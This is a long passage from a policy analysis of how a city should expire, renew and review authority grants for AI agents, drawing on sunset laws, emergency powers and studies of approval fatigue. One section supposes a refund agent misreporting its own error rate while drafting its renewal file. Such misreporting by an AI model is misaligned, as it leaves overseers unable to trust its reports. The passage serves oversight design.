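The comparison is convincing about the mechanism because the scheduled action was the same and only the way of stopping it changed. It does not estimate how often real agents leave work running. The tests used a local program and simulated actions, with no real AI agent, bank or outside supplier.

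The procedure also depends on a complete list of the systems involved, so it will miss any sub-agent that nobody recorded. If a supplier offers no way to block its system or find out what it is still doing, nobody can certify that the grant is quiescent. The city should ask for both features before it buys an agent, because it will have less bargaining power once staff depend on it.

### Hard stop, wind-down or human approval

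The city can stop an agent at once, let it finish some work, or let it continue only with human approval. Under a hard stop, the city blocks new actions and cancels any still in the queue. This is the right response to suspected fraud, and it does little harm to mail sorting, where a clerk can pick up the remaining letters. It is riskier for the bank-details agent, which might have updated a resident's record but not the payment system. If so, a person needs the authority and time to fix the mismatch.

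In a wind-down period, the agent finishes tasks that it began before the grant lapsed. This avoids leaving residents with half-finished claims, but it also lets any fault continue. Without a cap on the total, the refund agent could pay up to $40,000 during a five-day wind-down. The city should freeze the list of eligible tasks at the moment of lapse, cap the total paid, and set a final date.

With a fall-back to human approval, the service continues and the agent can still gather documents and suggest a decision, but a clerk must approve each payment. If each of 40 daily claims takes three minutes to check, the city needs two hours a day from clerks who can recognise a bad claim.

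The city should choose a method based on why the grant lapsed. If the city let it end because the agent was making mistakes, it should use a hard stop. If the agent's task is complete, a short wind-down is enough. If someone forgot to renew the grant, requiring human approval for a week or two keeps the service running while the city decides what to do. The ledger entry should name a default method in advance, since whoever forgot the renewal may also forget to choose one.

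### When the city can't afford a lapse

A renewal decision means little if the city has no other way to do the work. Suppose the refund backlog is gone, but residents still file 40 new claims a day. According to the ledger, Osei and Lund would need 20 hours a week to take over, assuming six minutes a claim. But neither clerk has paid a refund since 2024, and they may now need 15 minutes a claim, or 50 hours a week.

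Now suppose the agent develops a fault that costs the city $6,000 every four weeks. With staff time at $50 an hour, practised clerks could do four weeks of refunds for $4,000, so letting the grant lapse would save money. Clerks who are out of practice would cost $10,000, so a sensible manager might renew the grant even though she knows the agent is faulty. If nobody in the city could do the work, she would renew it almost regardless of how much the fault cost.

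The supplier can benefit from this dependence. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies a related problem, in which people build their work around an AI agent and a digital platform can then threaten to block it. That investment strengthens the bargaining position of whoever controls access. Supplier B would have similar power over the city's refunds and could raise its price just before a renewal. Zhang and Xu require that users be able to revoke an agent's access, but the city also needs someone to do the work afterwards.

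National security officials make a similar argument based on dependence. According to US government figures reported by Michigan Public, over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 surveillance. Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), a partisan page, quotes Warner as saying that the country "couldn't go without 702 for that six months". These statements may be true, but heavy reliance on a power doesn't prove that its current terms are right. Heavy reliance also makes it important to develop alternatives long before the power expires, but Cotton and Grassley sent their request in the final week.

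### Withdrawing the refund agent, hour by hour

In a rehearsed withdrawal, the city temporarily switches off an agent while it can still switch it back on. This tests whether the agent really stops and whether staff can take over its work. The city should hold the rehearsal about a month before the end date, so the results can inform the renewal decision.

Suppose the city withdraws the refund agent for five working days, starting on Wednesday 3 March 2027. At nine that morning, the agent has 31 unfinished claims. It hasn't opened 12 of them, is assessing nine, and is waiting for identity checks on four. It has approved the other six. The bank has the payment orders for five of these, and the sixth order failed overnight and is queued for another attempt.

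| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 9:00 | The revenue manager marks entry 87 as withdrawn and revokes the agent's token. Software lists the 31 open claims. |
| 9:10 | The city asks the bank to reject new orders under entry 87. |
| 9:25 | The queue resends the failed order. The bank accepts it because its system still relies on an earlier check of the token. |
| 9:40 | The bank confirms that its fence is in place and lists six orders that it accepted earlier. |
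| 10:00 | Osei and Lund start on the other claims. Lund's account no longer allows refunds, and restoring access takes an hour. |
| 13:00 | The revenue manager checks the six orders. One would go to an account whose details changed 12 days ago, so she cancels it and gives the claim to Lund. |
| 14:00 | The bank pays the other five. |
| 15:00 | The verification agent returns the four identity checks to the stopped agent's inbox, and a technician forwards them to the clerks. The verification agent continues its parking work under a separate grant. |
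| 17:00 | The clerks have settled 12 claims, and residents have filed 40 new ones. |

54 claims are waiting at the end of the day. These are the 25 the agent had not decided, the one the manager cancelled and the 40 new ones, minus the 12 the clerks settled. Under the ledger, the two clerks have four hours a day between them, enough for 16 claims at 15 minutes each. The number waiting would therefore grow by 24 on each of the next four days, reaching 150 by the following Tuesday evening. At an average of $200 a claim, the city would owe residents $30,000.

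The technical result is also indeterminate by Zhu and Wang's standard. The bank's log shows no accepted orders after 9:40, but Supplier B can't show whether its queue holds any more orders. The city should require the supplier to fix this before renewing the grant.

The city should also rehearse withdrawing the bank-details agent and the refund agent together, because both grants end on the same date and could lapse together. The ledger lists Osei and Lund as the fallback for both. Refunds would take them 50 hours a week and bank details at least 15, leaving at most 11 of their combined 76 working hours for everything else.

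A rehearsal can give a misleadingly good result if staff prepare for it or the city picks a quiet week. The city should choose an ordinary week and tell the clerks only that a rehearsal will happen sometime that quarter. It also needs a rule for ending the rehearsal early, such as switching the agent back on if any resident would wait more than ten days for a refund.

Between rehearsals, the city could send four of the 40 daily claims to the clerks to keep them in practice. At six minutes each, this would take two hours a week and cost about $5,200 a year. Practised clerks would save 30 hours, or $1,500, in each week without the agent, so the practice would pay for itself only if the agent were out of use for at least three and a half weeks or so a year. It may be worth the money even if the agent is never out of use, because without it the city might have to renew a faulty grant. The revenue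 manager should raise the fallback estimate in entry 87 from 20 hours a week to 50 until the clerks are faster.

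## Who may renew a grant and on what terms

The revenue manager is the obvious person to renew the refund agent's grant when it ends on 31 March 2027, because she approved it and understands the work. But if it lapses, her department has to find 50 hours of staff time a week, so she has a strong reason to renew it whatever the evidence. Legislatures have faced this problem with state agencies and emergency powers since the 1970s. Their experience suggests that an end date does little unless the rules also settle who can renew the power and what they have to show.

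### Why states adopted sunset laws and then dropped them

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and Alabama, Florida and Louisiana followed the same year. Another 19 states joined in 1977, and 36 states had such laws by 1981, according to Daniels in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. The laws put agencies and licensing boards on review cycles of four to 12 years and abolished any that the legislature did not re-create.

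States closed 271 boards and agencies in the first six years. The political scientist Richard Kearney, whose 1990 survey Daniels reports, counted 325 closures in total by January 1989. The pace had dropped from about 45 closures a year to about eight, probably because states closed the easiest ones first. Closures didn't always shrink government. Florida closed 90 agencies from 1978 onwards but created 104 new ones.

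Kearney also found that 12 states had already repealed or suspended their laws, though some of them had closed many agencies, including 50 in Illinois and 28 in Arkansas. Apart from Illinois, the states that dropped out had weak legislatures, with part-time members and few professional staff to carry out the reviews. Yet an earlier study by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson, which Daniels also describes, had linked weak legislatures with adopting sunset laws, so the states that most wanted help overseeing agencies were the least able to do the reviews. Alabama's legislature took on so many reviews at the start that it could not examine the agencies seriously. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than the state gained by closing programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

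Later counts depend on what qualifies as a sunset law. In a 2001 survey cited by the Center for Effective Government, 32 of 45 responding states had used a sunset process at some point, and half of those had dropped it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists only five repeals, but it counts some states as having sunsets when they merely attach end dates to particular laws.

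Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 recent reviews in 11 states, of which 104 (21%) ended a board or law. Ohio, which reviews many small committees, accounts for 79 of the 104, and without it the share falls to 11%. In a sample of 15 reports, which they call suggestive rather than scientific, seven bodies continued with significant changes or recommendations, five continued without them, and two closed. A reviewer who can only approve or reject an AI grant would be unable to renew it on tighter terms, which is the most common useful result.

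Quandt finds that sunset clauses bring the most consistent gains when they apply to whole agencies. End dates on individual rules helped only where legislators exercised real oversight and a rule lapsed unless they voted to keep it. AI grants resemble individual rules more than agencies, so the city can't expect good results from end dates alone.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas kept its sunset law and gave the reviews to a permanent body, the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators, two members of the public and its own staff. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the process, which takes nearly two years.

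1. State law gives the agency an end date. The legislature can continue it for up to 12 years at a time, but only by passing a bill.
2. The agency writes a self-evaluation covering its performance, its problems and the laws it would like changed. Agencies with a 2027 date had to file theirs by September 2025.
3. The commission's staff check the self-evaluation, consult the state auditor and other officials, and take confidential comments from the public. They then publish their own report.
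4. The commission holds a public hearing on the report and votes on its recommendations at a later meeting.
5. Legislators receive a bill containing the recommendations, which they can amend or reject.
6. If no bill passes, the agency ends. It may take up to a year to close down, normally with its full powers.

According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the commission had conducted 603 reviews by September 2025. Texas had abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 after moving or merging their functions. Those 96 closures equal about 16% of the reviews. The commission also reports $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar of its own funding. The commission is assessing its own value here, and the total includes about $135 million that it expects the state to save over the five years after the 2025 session.

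The most recent prominent closure was that of the Texas Lottery Commission, which reviewers had found passive in some of its critical functions. Legislators passed neither of the two bills that would have continued it, and it ended on 1 September 2025. The legislature moved the lottery itself to the state's licensing department and gave it a new end date in 2029. The city can likewise separate the task from whoever performs it. If it refuses to renew the refund agent's grant, residents can still get refunds from clerks or a different agent.

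The threat of expiry is weaker when nobody can do without the agency. In 2009 Texas legislators ended their regular session without renewing the state's transportation department, and the governor had to call them back for a special session. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use these "must pass" bills to enlarge government, and it wants to repeal the provisions that make the bills necessary. The complaint fairly describes how lobbyists treat any bill that has to pass, but without the automatic end date, legislators could ignore the commission's reports. A better answer for the city is to keep enough practised clerks to do any agent's work if its grant isn't renewed.

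Texas now also requires the commission to consider how an agency uses AI, how the agency oversees that use, and whether the AI affects the agency's ability to do its job. This means an outside reviewer examines a state agency's AI, but a 12-year review cycle is much too slow for software.

### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the person who holds a power renew it without anyone else's agreement. A president who declares a national emergency gains access to special powers in other statutes. The emergency ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice continuing it. A House record on congress.wiki (2026) shows that in March 2026 the president continued an emergency declared the previous April.

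The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979 and concerns Iran. By November 2025 presidents had renewed it 46 times. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 active emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* notes that some experts consider the annual renewals a formality.

When a national emergency ends, it is usually because a president revokes it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 33 declared up to 14 September 2001, only one of which it records as expiring for lack of renewal. That emergency protected Russian assets connected with uranium taken from nuclear weapons, and it expired in June 2013, a year after the president had declared a new one protecting the same property. Another technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because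 the renewal notice came late. A third, from April 1980, appears never to have been renewed or ended. Because a lapse on paper can pass without anyone acting on it, software should block the refund agent on its end date instead of relying on someone to notice.

The Act also requires Congress to review each emergency. At least every six months, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it. For the Iran emergency alone, that deadline had passed 90 times by November 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Frank Church, who had helped design the law, met as required in two consecutive periods in 1979–80. After that, the report found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting to discuss ending an emergency until a member introduced a resolution in 2005–06. Congress now treats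 the duty as an opportunity to vote if a member proposes it. Failing to hold a review has no effect on the emergency, so members have little reason to spend time on one.

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it.

Congress also has less power to end an emergency than the Act's designers intended. They wanted it to be able to do so without the president's signature. Dayton explains in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* that a 1983 Supreme Court case ended this arrangement, so presidents can now veto a resolution to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's border emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not find the two-thirds majorities needed to override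 him. If all 100 senators vote, a president needs the support of only 34 to keep an emergency going.

The Brennan Center proposes that emergencies end after about 30 days unless Congress approves them, and that each renewal also require Congress's approval. A president would then need a majority in both houses to continue an emergency. This would change the outcome mainly because the president, rather than those who want to end the emergency, would have to assemble the votes.

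### Counterterrorism powers that did expire

Legislatures have kept control of renewal for many counterterrorism powers, with mixed results. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set several of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It postponed the date twice by a few weeks, and in March 2006 it made most of those powers permanent. It kept end dates on the rest and extended those dates in 2010 without reforms.

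The city's rules should forbid two of these steps. A renewal should never remove the end date, since this would make a temporary grant permanent when attention is highest and the deadline is closest. Short extensions are sometimes necessary, but the city should allow only one per renewal, of no more than 30 days. Otherwise a department could keep an agent running by never finishing the paperwork.

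Expiry has also ended counterterrorism powers. In March 2020 the US House of Representatives left without voting on an extension of the remaining Patriot Act provisions, and they lapsed. A 2001 Canadian law let police detain people to prevent a terrorist attack and let judges compel witnesses to testify before any trial. The House of Commons voted against extending these powers in February 2007, and they expired. Parliament brought them back in 2013.

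The powers' supporters in both countries lost because they could not assemble a majority in time. Opponents in the American case did not have to win a repeal vote, nor did they when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. Canadian authorities had hardly used their two powers, which made the powers easier to give up. These cases show that expiry can end a power that a president or prime minister wants to keep, provided that someone else has to vote to renew it, though they don't show that legislators are good at identifying powers that don't work.

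### Separating the user from the decision

In the city, the manager who uses an agent should apply for renewal, and somebody who doesn't depend on the agent should decide. The revenue manager knows more about refunds than anyone who might decide in her place, so she should explain the work and answer questions. But if she also decides, she is renewing an arrangement she depends on, like a president extending an emergency that gives him extra powers.

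The council can't decide every renewal itself. Suppose 20 of the 120 grants have three-month terms because they move money or affect people's rights, and the other 100 have 18-month terms. The city then makes about 147 renewal decisions a year. For the 20 sensitive grants, a senior official outside the department could decide three renewals in a row and the council the fourth. Councillors would then vote on each sensitive grant once a year, or about five grants a quarter.

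Managers could decide the other 67 or so renewals for one another, about five each a year. The city should assign these at random. If the parks and library managers always reviewed each other's grants, each would have a reason to be generous.

### Who has to prove what

Under C.R.S. Section 24-34-104, a Colorado agency bears the burden of showing at its hearing that the public still needs it and that it regulates in the least restrictive way consistent with the public interest. The equivalent for an AI grant is showing that the agent is still needed and has the narrowest authority that will do the job.

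The revenue manager could not satisfy the first part by pointing to the backlog of 2,600 claims, because the agent has cleared it. She would have to show that residents still file 40 new claims a day and that clerks can't handle them at a reasonable cost. For the second part, she would have to explain why the agent still needs any authority it hasn't used.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody has checked the agent's refunds, neither the manager nor an opponent can show whether it makes mistakes. Under Colorado's rule, the grant should lapse, or continue only with human approval, until someone checks.

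The city should say in advance how much checking is enough. If a clerk examines 59 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors, the city can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because a 5% rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). At six minutes a refund, this takes about six hours and costs $295. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 refunds and costs about $1,500, which is excessive every quarter but may be sensible for the council's annual vote. For mail sorting, a count of misdirected letters would be enough.

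### Reviewing grants together and voting on them separately

Renewing grants as a package makes it easy for a weak grant to pass alongside strong ones. In Colorado, each bill can continue only one agency, and its title must name that agency. No legislator may sponsor more than two bills to continue agencies or functions in a session, according to *2026 Legislative Session Sunset Review Hearings* (Jackson, 2026). The state is less strict with advisory committees, which share a single review report.

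Related grants share an end date so that one person can see how they interact. The city can keep this benefit by holding one hearing for the group before voting on each grant separately. After the hearing on residents' money, for example, councillors might renew the bank-details grant as it stands, but renew the refund grant only if clerks handle claims from residents whose bank details have just changed.

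Renewing low-risk grants in a batch is acceptable if the person deciding can easily remove any one grant from the batch. Many US city councils approve routine business this way. They vote once on a "consent agenda", but any member can ask to remove an item and discuss it separately.

### An independent report before the decision

In both Texas and Colorado, someone other than the agency reports on it before legislators decide whether to keep it. *The Sunset Process*, from the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, explains that if Colorado's reviewers recommend keeping an agency, they must demonstrate the public need for it at the hearing. But these reviewers work in the Department of Regulatory Agencies, which also houses most of the agencies they review. Texas's reviewers work for the legislature, and the public members of the Texas commission cannot be lobbyists for a profession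 or body connected with an agency under review, or own more than 10% of a business that such an agency regulates.

The city's reviewer should therefore answer to the council and have no role in buying or running the agents. Reporting on only the 20 sensitive grants would mean 80 reports a year. At four hours each, that is 320 hours, or roughly a fifth of a full-time job. The states that dropped their sunset laws show why the city should set aside these hours before deciding the terms. A town that can't spare the hours would do better to make fewer sensitive grants than to schedule reviews nobody has time for.

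The resulting rules might look like this.

| | Low-risk grants, such as mail sorting | Sensitive grants, such as refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest term | 18 months | Three months |
| Who applies | The manager who uses the agent | The manager who uses the agent |
| Who decides | Another manager, chosen by lot | A senior official outside the department, and the council every fourth time |
| What the applicant must show | The work still exists and errors are cheap to correct | A continuing need, a clean sample of decisions, and no narrower grant that would work |
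| Who reports first | Nobody, unless the person deciding asks | The council's reviewer |
| How the city decides | In batches, with the option to remove any grant | One grant at a time, after a joint hearing |

### When the agent or its supplier prepares the file

The revenue manager might not write her own renewal application. The refund agent can summarise thousands of claims in minutes, and Supplier B knows which faults have appeared in other cities, so either could prepare most of the file. Similarly, a Texas review begins with a self-evaluation by the agency at risk of abolition. Texas accepts this conflict of interest because the agency has information that nobody else has, and the commission must by law verify what the agency submits.

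Supplier B has an obvious conflict of interest because it earns $10,000 a year from the work. The agent's conflict is less obvious, since it may write a misleading file even if it has no preference about its own renewal. A system that makes a mistake can make the same mistake when it reviews its work. Suppose the agent pays 2,500 refunds in a quarter and 50 are wrong. If it recognises only ten of the errors, it will honestly report an error rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 2%.

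*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares advanced AI systems with government agencies. Legislatures delegate power to agencies, which know more about their subjects than legislators or judges do but may drift from their original purpose. Judges often can't tell whether an agency reached the best technical decision, but they can check how the agency reached it. In the United States, agencies have to consider the whole record of evidence and give their true reasons, rather than a justification invented afterwards. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI that helps to govern AI. Delegations should have a specific and limited purpose, the public should have a say, and people might keep the most important decisions for themselves. In one example, an AI works out a threshold for testing dangerous systems, but an accountable person may still need to accept or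 reject it.

Caputo describes the analysis as preliminary, and none of the examples involves an AI system helping to renew its own authority. In that case, the argument supports letting the agent collect evidence and draft the file while a person decides. The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with its decision. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about a human agency, but doesn't test this. For now, the city should give more weight to facts that a clerk can check than to the agent's explanations.

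The requirement is easier to apply to the people who sign the file. If the revenue manager wants to renew the grant because no clerk can do the work, the ledger should record that as the reason, even if the agent wrote about speed in its draft. The council would then know that it has a staffing problem to solve before the next renewal.

Several safeguards follow from the ways a file can mislead.

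- The city should choose the measures when it makes the grant. A supplier that chooses them at renewal can report average speed and leave out wrongly refused claims.
- The file should come with the action log, so that the reviewer can recalculate the figures. Anyone reading it should be able to see which parts the agent, the supplier and the manager wrote.
- The reviewer should draw the sample of refunds from the bank's records, and a clerk should check them without seeing the agent's assessment. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 70% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.
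- Residents need a way to complain that doesn't pass through any agent under review. In this city an AI agent sorts the incoming mail, so a letter complaining about AI could easily end up in the wrong pile.
- No agent should be able to edit its ledger entry, submit its own application or change its end date.

The reviewer could also ask a second AI system to look for weaknesses in the file. It should run on a different supplier's model, because a copy of the first system's model would probably miss the same weaknesses. Even then, the second system is more useful for suggesting what to check than for certifying that nothing is wrong.

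Banning agents and suppliers from preparing files would avoid the conflict, but the city would lose what the supplier knows about failures elsewhere, and clerks would spend days compiling figures that software could produce in minutes. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Caputo thinks everyone working on AI governance probably already uses chatbots for research and editing, and busy managers are probably no different. If the city permits the agent's help and requires it to be labelled, the reviewer at least knows which claims to check first.

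## Keeping reviewers from approving everything

The city's rules on who may renew a grant achieve nothing if that person approves the file without reading it. Renewal without real examination, often called rubber-stamping, is hard to detect because it leaves the same record as a careful review.

### Why frequent requests get less attention

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something that recurs without consequence, as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Reviewers tend to habituate to approval requests because nearly all of them are harmless. If one request in 100 is bad, a manager who approves everything unread is right 99 times out of 100 and saves the time it would take to read them. Her colleagues will complain the same day if she refuses a request they need approved, but months may pass before anyone notices that she approved a bad one.

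Each extra harmless request weakens the review of the others. Managers who have to approve every small change to the parking agent get used to saying yes, and they may then approve changes to the refund agent just as readily.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Some of the best recent data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%, though Anthropic may have counted differently.

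Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

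Either habituation or tiredness could explain this decline. The testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation, or less careful because they weren't protecting their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The city should give more weight to the decline during a session than to the exact percentages.

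Habits also change over months. An earlier Anthropic study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step. Some may have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. Stepping in this way may be a better use of attention than approving every step, but someone has to be watching, and nobody watches the refund agent all day.

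Frequent prompts can also lead people to grant wider permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved commands automatically. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. If city staff did the same, they would create standing permissions that the ledger didn't record.

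### How companies review staff access rights

Managers in many companies periodically review which systems and records each employee can use, and decide which access rights to keep. These reviews are more like the city's renewals than a programmer's prompts are, because they concern standing permissions.

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people about this work for *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014) and identified five difficulties: the number of rights, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. Experts whom Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues interviewed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024) described much the same problems. Some organisations need only one review a year but hold one every quarter because they worry that too few managers will take part.

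*Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) reprints a 2021 study of one real quarterly review of access rights at a large European company. Kern (2026) identifies the company as a telecommunications provider. It asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the rights, removed 1.2% and left the rest undecided.

Nobody knows how many rights the reviewers should have removed. The ten experts in the study by Baumer and colleagues estimated that about 23% of rights in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. If that was true of this company, the reviewers caught at most about 5% of the excessive rights. This figure is rough because the experts weren't describing this company.

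Groll and colleagues also looked for individual mistakes. Their software predicted how other reviewers would have decided each case and flagged 33 approvals in one large system as suspicious. Experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. In one example, a manager removed the rights of two employees who had left the company, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four of their other rights. More care would not have helped the administrator, who needed better information. Some other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly. The software flagged only the most suspicious approvals, so the study doesn't show how common mistakes were.

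Reviewers can do much better under good conditions. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students to review 160 rights in an invented marketing department, using a one-page description that contained everything they needed. Half of the rights were excessive, and the students removed about three-quarters of those. They still leaned towards approval. Students whose forms had no preselected answer kept 57.8% of the rights when they should have kept 50%, even though a refusal could not inconvenience anyone real. The researchers suggest that people prefer to leave existing arrangements alone. Some of the researchers work for Nexis, whose software the students used.

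None of these access reviews involved AI agents. Unlike an employee, who may never use an unneeded right, an agent may use whatever access it has thousands of times a day. The studies are more informative about reviewers, because a city manager with a list of unfamiliar permissions faces much the same task, though with the advantage of having only a few renewals a year to decide.

### What inattention costs

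Suppose a grant has gone wrong, and a reviewer has a probability p of catching the fault at each review. If each term lasts T, the first review comes T/2 after the fault begins, on average. The reviewer needs 1/p reviews on average to catch it, so the fault lasts for another 1/p − 1 terms after the first review. In total, it survives for

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

The table applies this to the refund agent, which has a three-month term and costs the city $20,000 a year when it goes wrong.

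| Chance of catching the fault at each review | Average time before someone catches it | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.5 months | $2,500 |
| 50% | 4.5 months | $7,500 |
| 10% | 28.5 months | $47,500 |
| 5% | 58.5 months | $97,500 |

On average, a fault lasts 19 times as long if each review has a 10% chance of catching it as it does if each review is certain to. More frequent reviews can make faults last longer if reviewers pay less attention to each review. Suppose the city moves from quarterly to monthly reviews, and each review's chance of catching a fault falls from 50% to 10%. The average fault would then last 9.5 months instead of 4.5. The formula for setting terms assumes that reviewers catch every fault, so the city should find out how many they catch before it shortens any term.

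### Holding fewer reviews and spending longer on each

Reviewing all 120 grants every quarter, at 10 minutes each, would take the city 80 hours a year. Ten minutes is long enough to read a ledger entry and skim a file, but not to question either.

The city can use the same 80 hours better by reviewing low-risk grants less often. Under the terms it has already set, about 67 low-risk grants and 80 sensitive ones come up for renewal each year. At ten minutes each, the low-risk renewals take about 11 hours. That leaves 69 hours, or almost 52 minutes for each sensitive renewal, not counting the time the council's reviewer spends on the independent report.

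There is some evidence that people examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in attention, since people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Baumer and colleagues found no overall link between how long the students took and how accurate they were, but the six who finished in six minutes or less, spending no more than about two seconds on each right, did much worse. The study's accuracy score averages the share of needed rights that employees have and the share of unneeded rights that they don't have. It started at 87% and rose to 91% on average after the reviews, but for these six students it fell to 77%. Six people are too few to set a precise threshold, but the city could have a second person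 check any renewal that somebody approves within seconds.

Another option is to let software handle routine checks so that people have fewer decisions to make. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. However, in the company's earlier tests on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, the check missed 17%. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The software can check whether a payment fits the refund agent's grant, but the council has to decide whether the agent should have that grant. The software would also hold some of the city's authority, so it would need its own ledger entry.

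### Showing reviewers what an agent has used

A clearer display mainly saves time. Jaferian and colleagues designed a screen for access reviews and compared it with two commercial products in a study of 340 people. The new screen made reviewers faster in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

Information about actual use may do more to change decisions. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) followed 23 Android phone users for 22 days in 2014. In the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. In the second, participants could use a permission manager to block an app's access to data such as their location or contacts. Fifteen of them blocked 272 permissions, but interest soon faded.

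For the last eight days, participants also received a daily message stating how many times their apps had accessed one type of data and naming some of the apps. Twenty-two of the 23 reviewed their permissions again, and 16 blocked another 122 in total. The paper's summary puts the share who blocked more permissions at 58%, while its detailed results show that 14 people (61%) did so directly after a message. One participant learned that apps had accessed his location 4,182 times, and later deleted a weather app that was responsible for many of them. Over the two weeks, participants restored only seven of the 394 permissions they had blocked, so they apparently regretted few of their decisions.

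Spice (2015) wrote in a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy*, that people "rapidly act" once they learn the numbers. This describes the first messages better than the later ones. When participants received a second message about the same type of data, four days after the first, the share who opened their settings fell from 56% to 27%. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest that later messages omit apps the user has already accepted. Some participants also dismissed messages that came at a bad time, while they were at work or out running.

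The study was small and had no control group, and participants always received the messages after a week with the permission manager. They were also protecting their own data, whereas a city manager is usually protecting someone else's money or records. The study is reasonable evidence that usage figures can prompt a review, but weak evidence about how much authority managers would withdraw from AI agents.

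The city could put a short summary of use at the top of each renewal file. For the refund agent, it might show that the agent paid 2,500 refunds last quarter, none above $300, and that 31 went to accounts whose details had changed within the past 30 days. Those figures would help reviewers judge the $500 limit and the risk of forged letters. The summary should start with whatever has changed since the last renewal, so that it doesn't become another routine page.

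### Written reasons and a change of reviewer

Having to write a reason can make a reviewer think, but it can also become a formality. One of the experts interviewed by Baumer and colleagues had worked with a company that required a note for every access right, and one user typed question marks in every box. The city should ask for written reasons only for its 80 sensitive renewals a year. A specific question, such as "Which of its powers did this agent not use, and why should it keep them?", is harder to evade than an empty box. The council's reviewer should read some of the answers, since nobody will take the question seriously if the answers go unread.

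In the student experiment, preselecting "refuse" on the form cut the share of rights that people kept from 57.8% to 51.8%, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate. The rights they removed included more that employees needed. The city's grants should still lapse if nobody acts, but the review form should have no answer preselected.

Changing reviewers helps when a fault persists because of what one person doesn't know. In the formula for how long a fault survives, each review is an independent chance to catch it, so with a 50% chance each time, only about 6% of faults would survive four reviews. But an official who always recognises half of the possible faults and never recognises the others also catches 50% on average, and the faults she misses would survive any number of her reviews. A second official with different knowledge might catch some of them. The telecommunications company's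 manager and administrator differed in this way, since only one of them knew that the two employees had left.

Rotation also brings in reviewers who know less about the work, and Baumer and colleagues list lack of knowledge among the main difficulties of access reviews. None of these studies tested rotation directly. The council already takes a fresh look at each sensitive grant in its yearly vote. The city could also replace the senior official every two years and have the outgoing one leave notes on each grant.

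### Planting grants that ought to be refused

The city can measure how well people review grants by adding a few test applications that they should reject. Anthropic used this method in its experiment with dangerous commands. Groll explains that companies that pay crowds of people to label data similarly include items whose correct labels they already know.

The council's reviewer would write the test applications and keep a sealed list of them. Each should have a flaw that a careful reader could find in the file or the ledger. For example:

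- The application asks for a refund limit of $700, although the council lets the revenue manager approve only $500.
- The reason is a backlog that the city cleared a year ago.
- The agent passes work to another system that has no ledger entry.
- The agent would change residents' postal addresses, and another agent already changes their bank details.

The software that issues credentials must recognise every test application, so that approving one never gives a real agent any authority. The city should tell everyone who decides renewals that tests take place, but not when.

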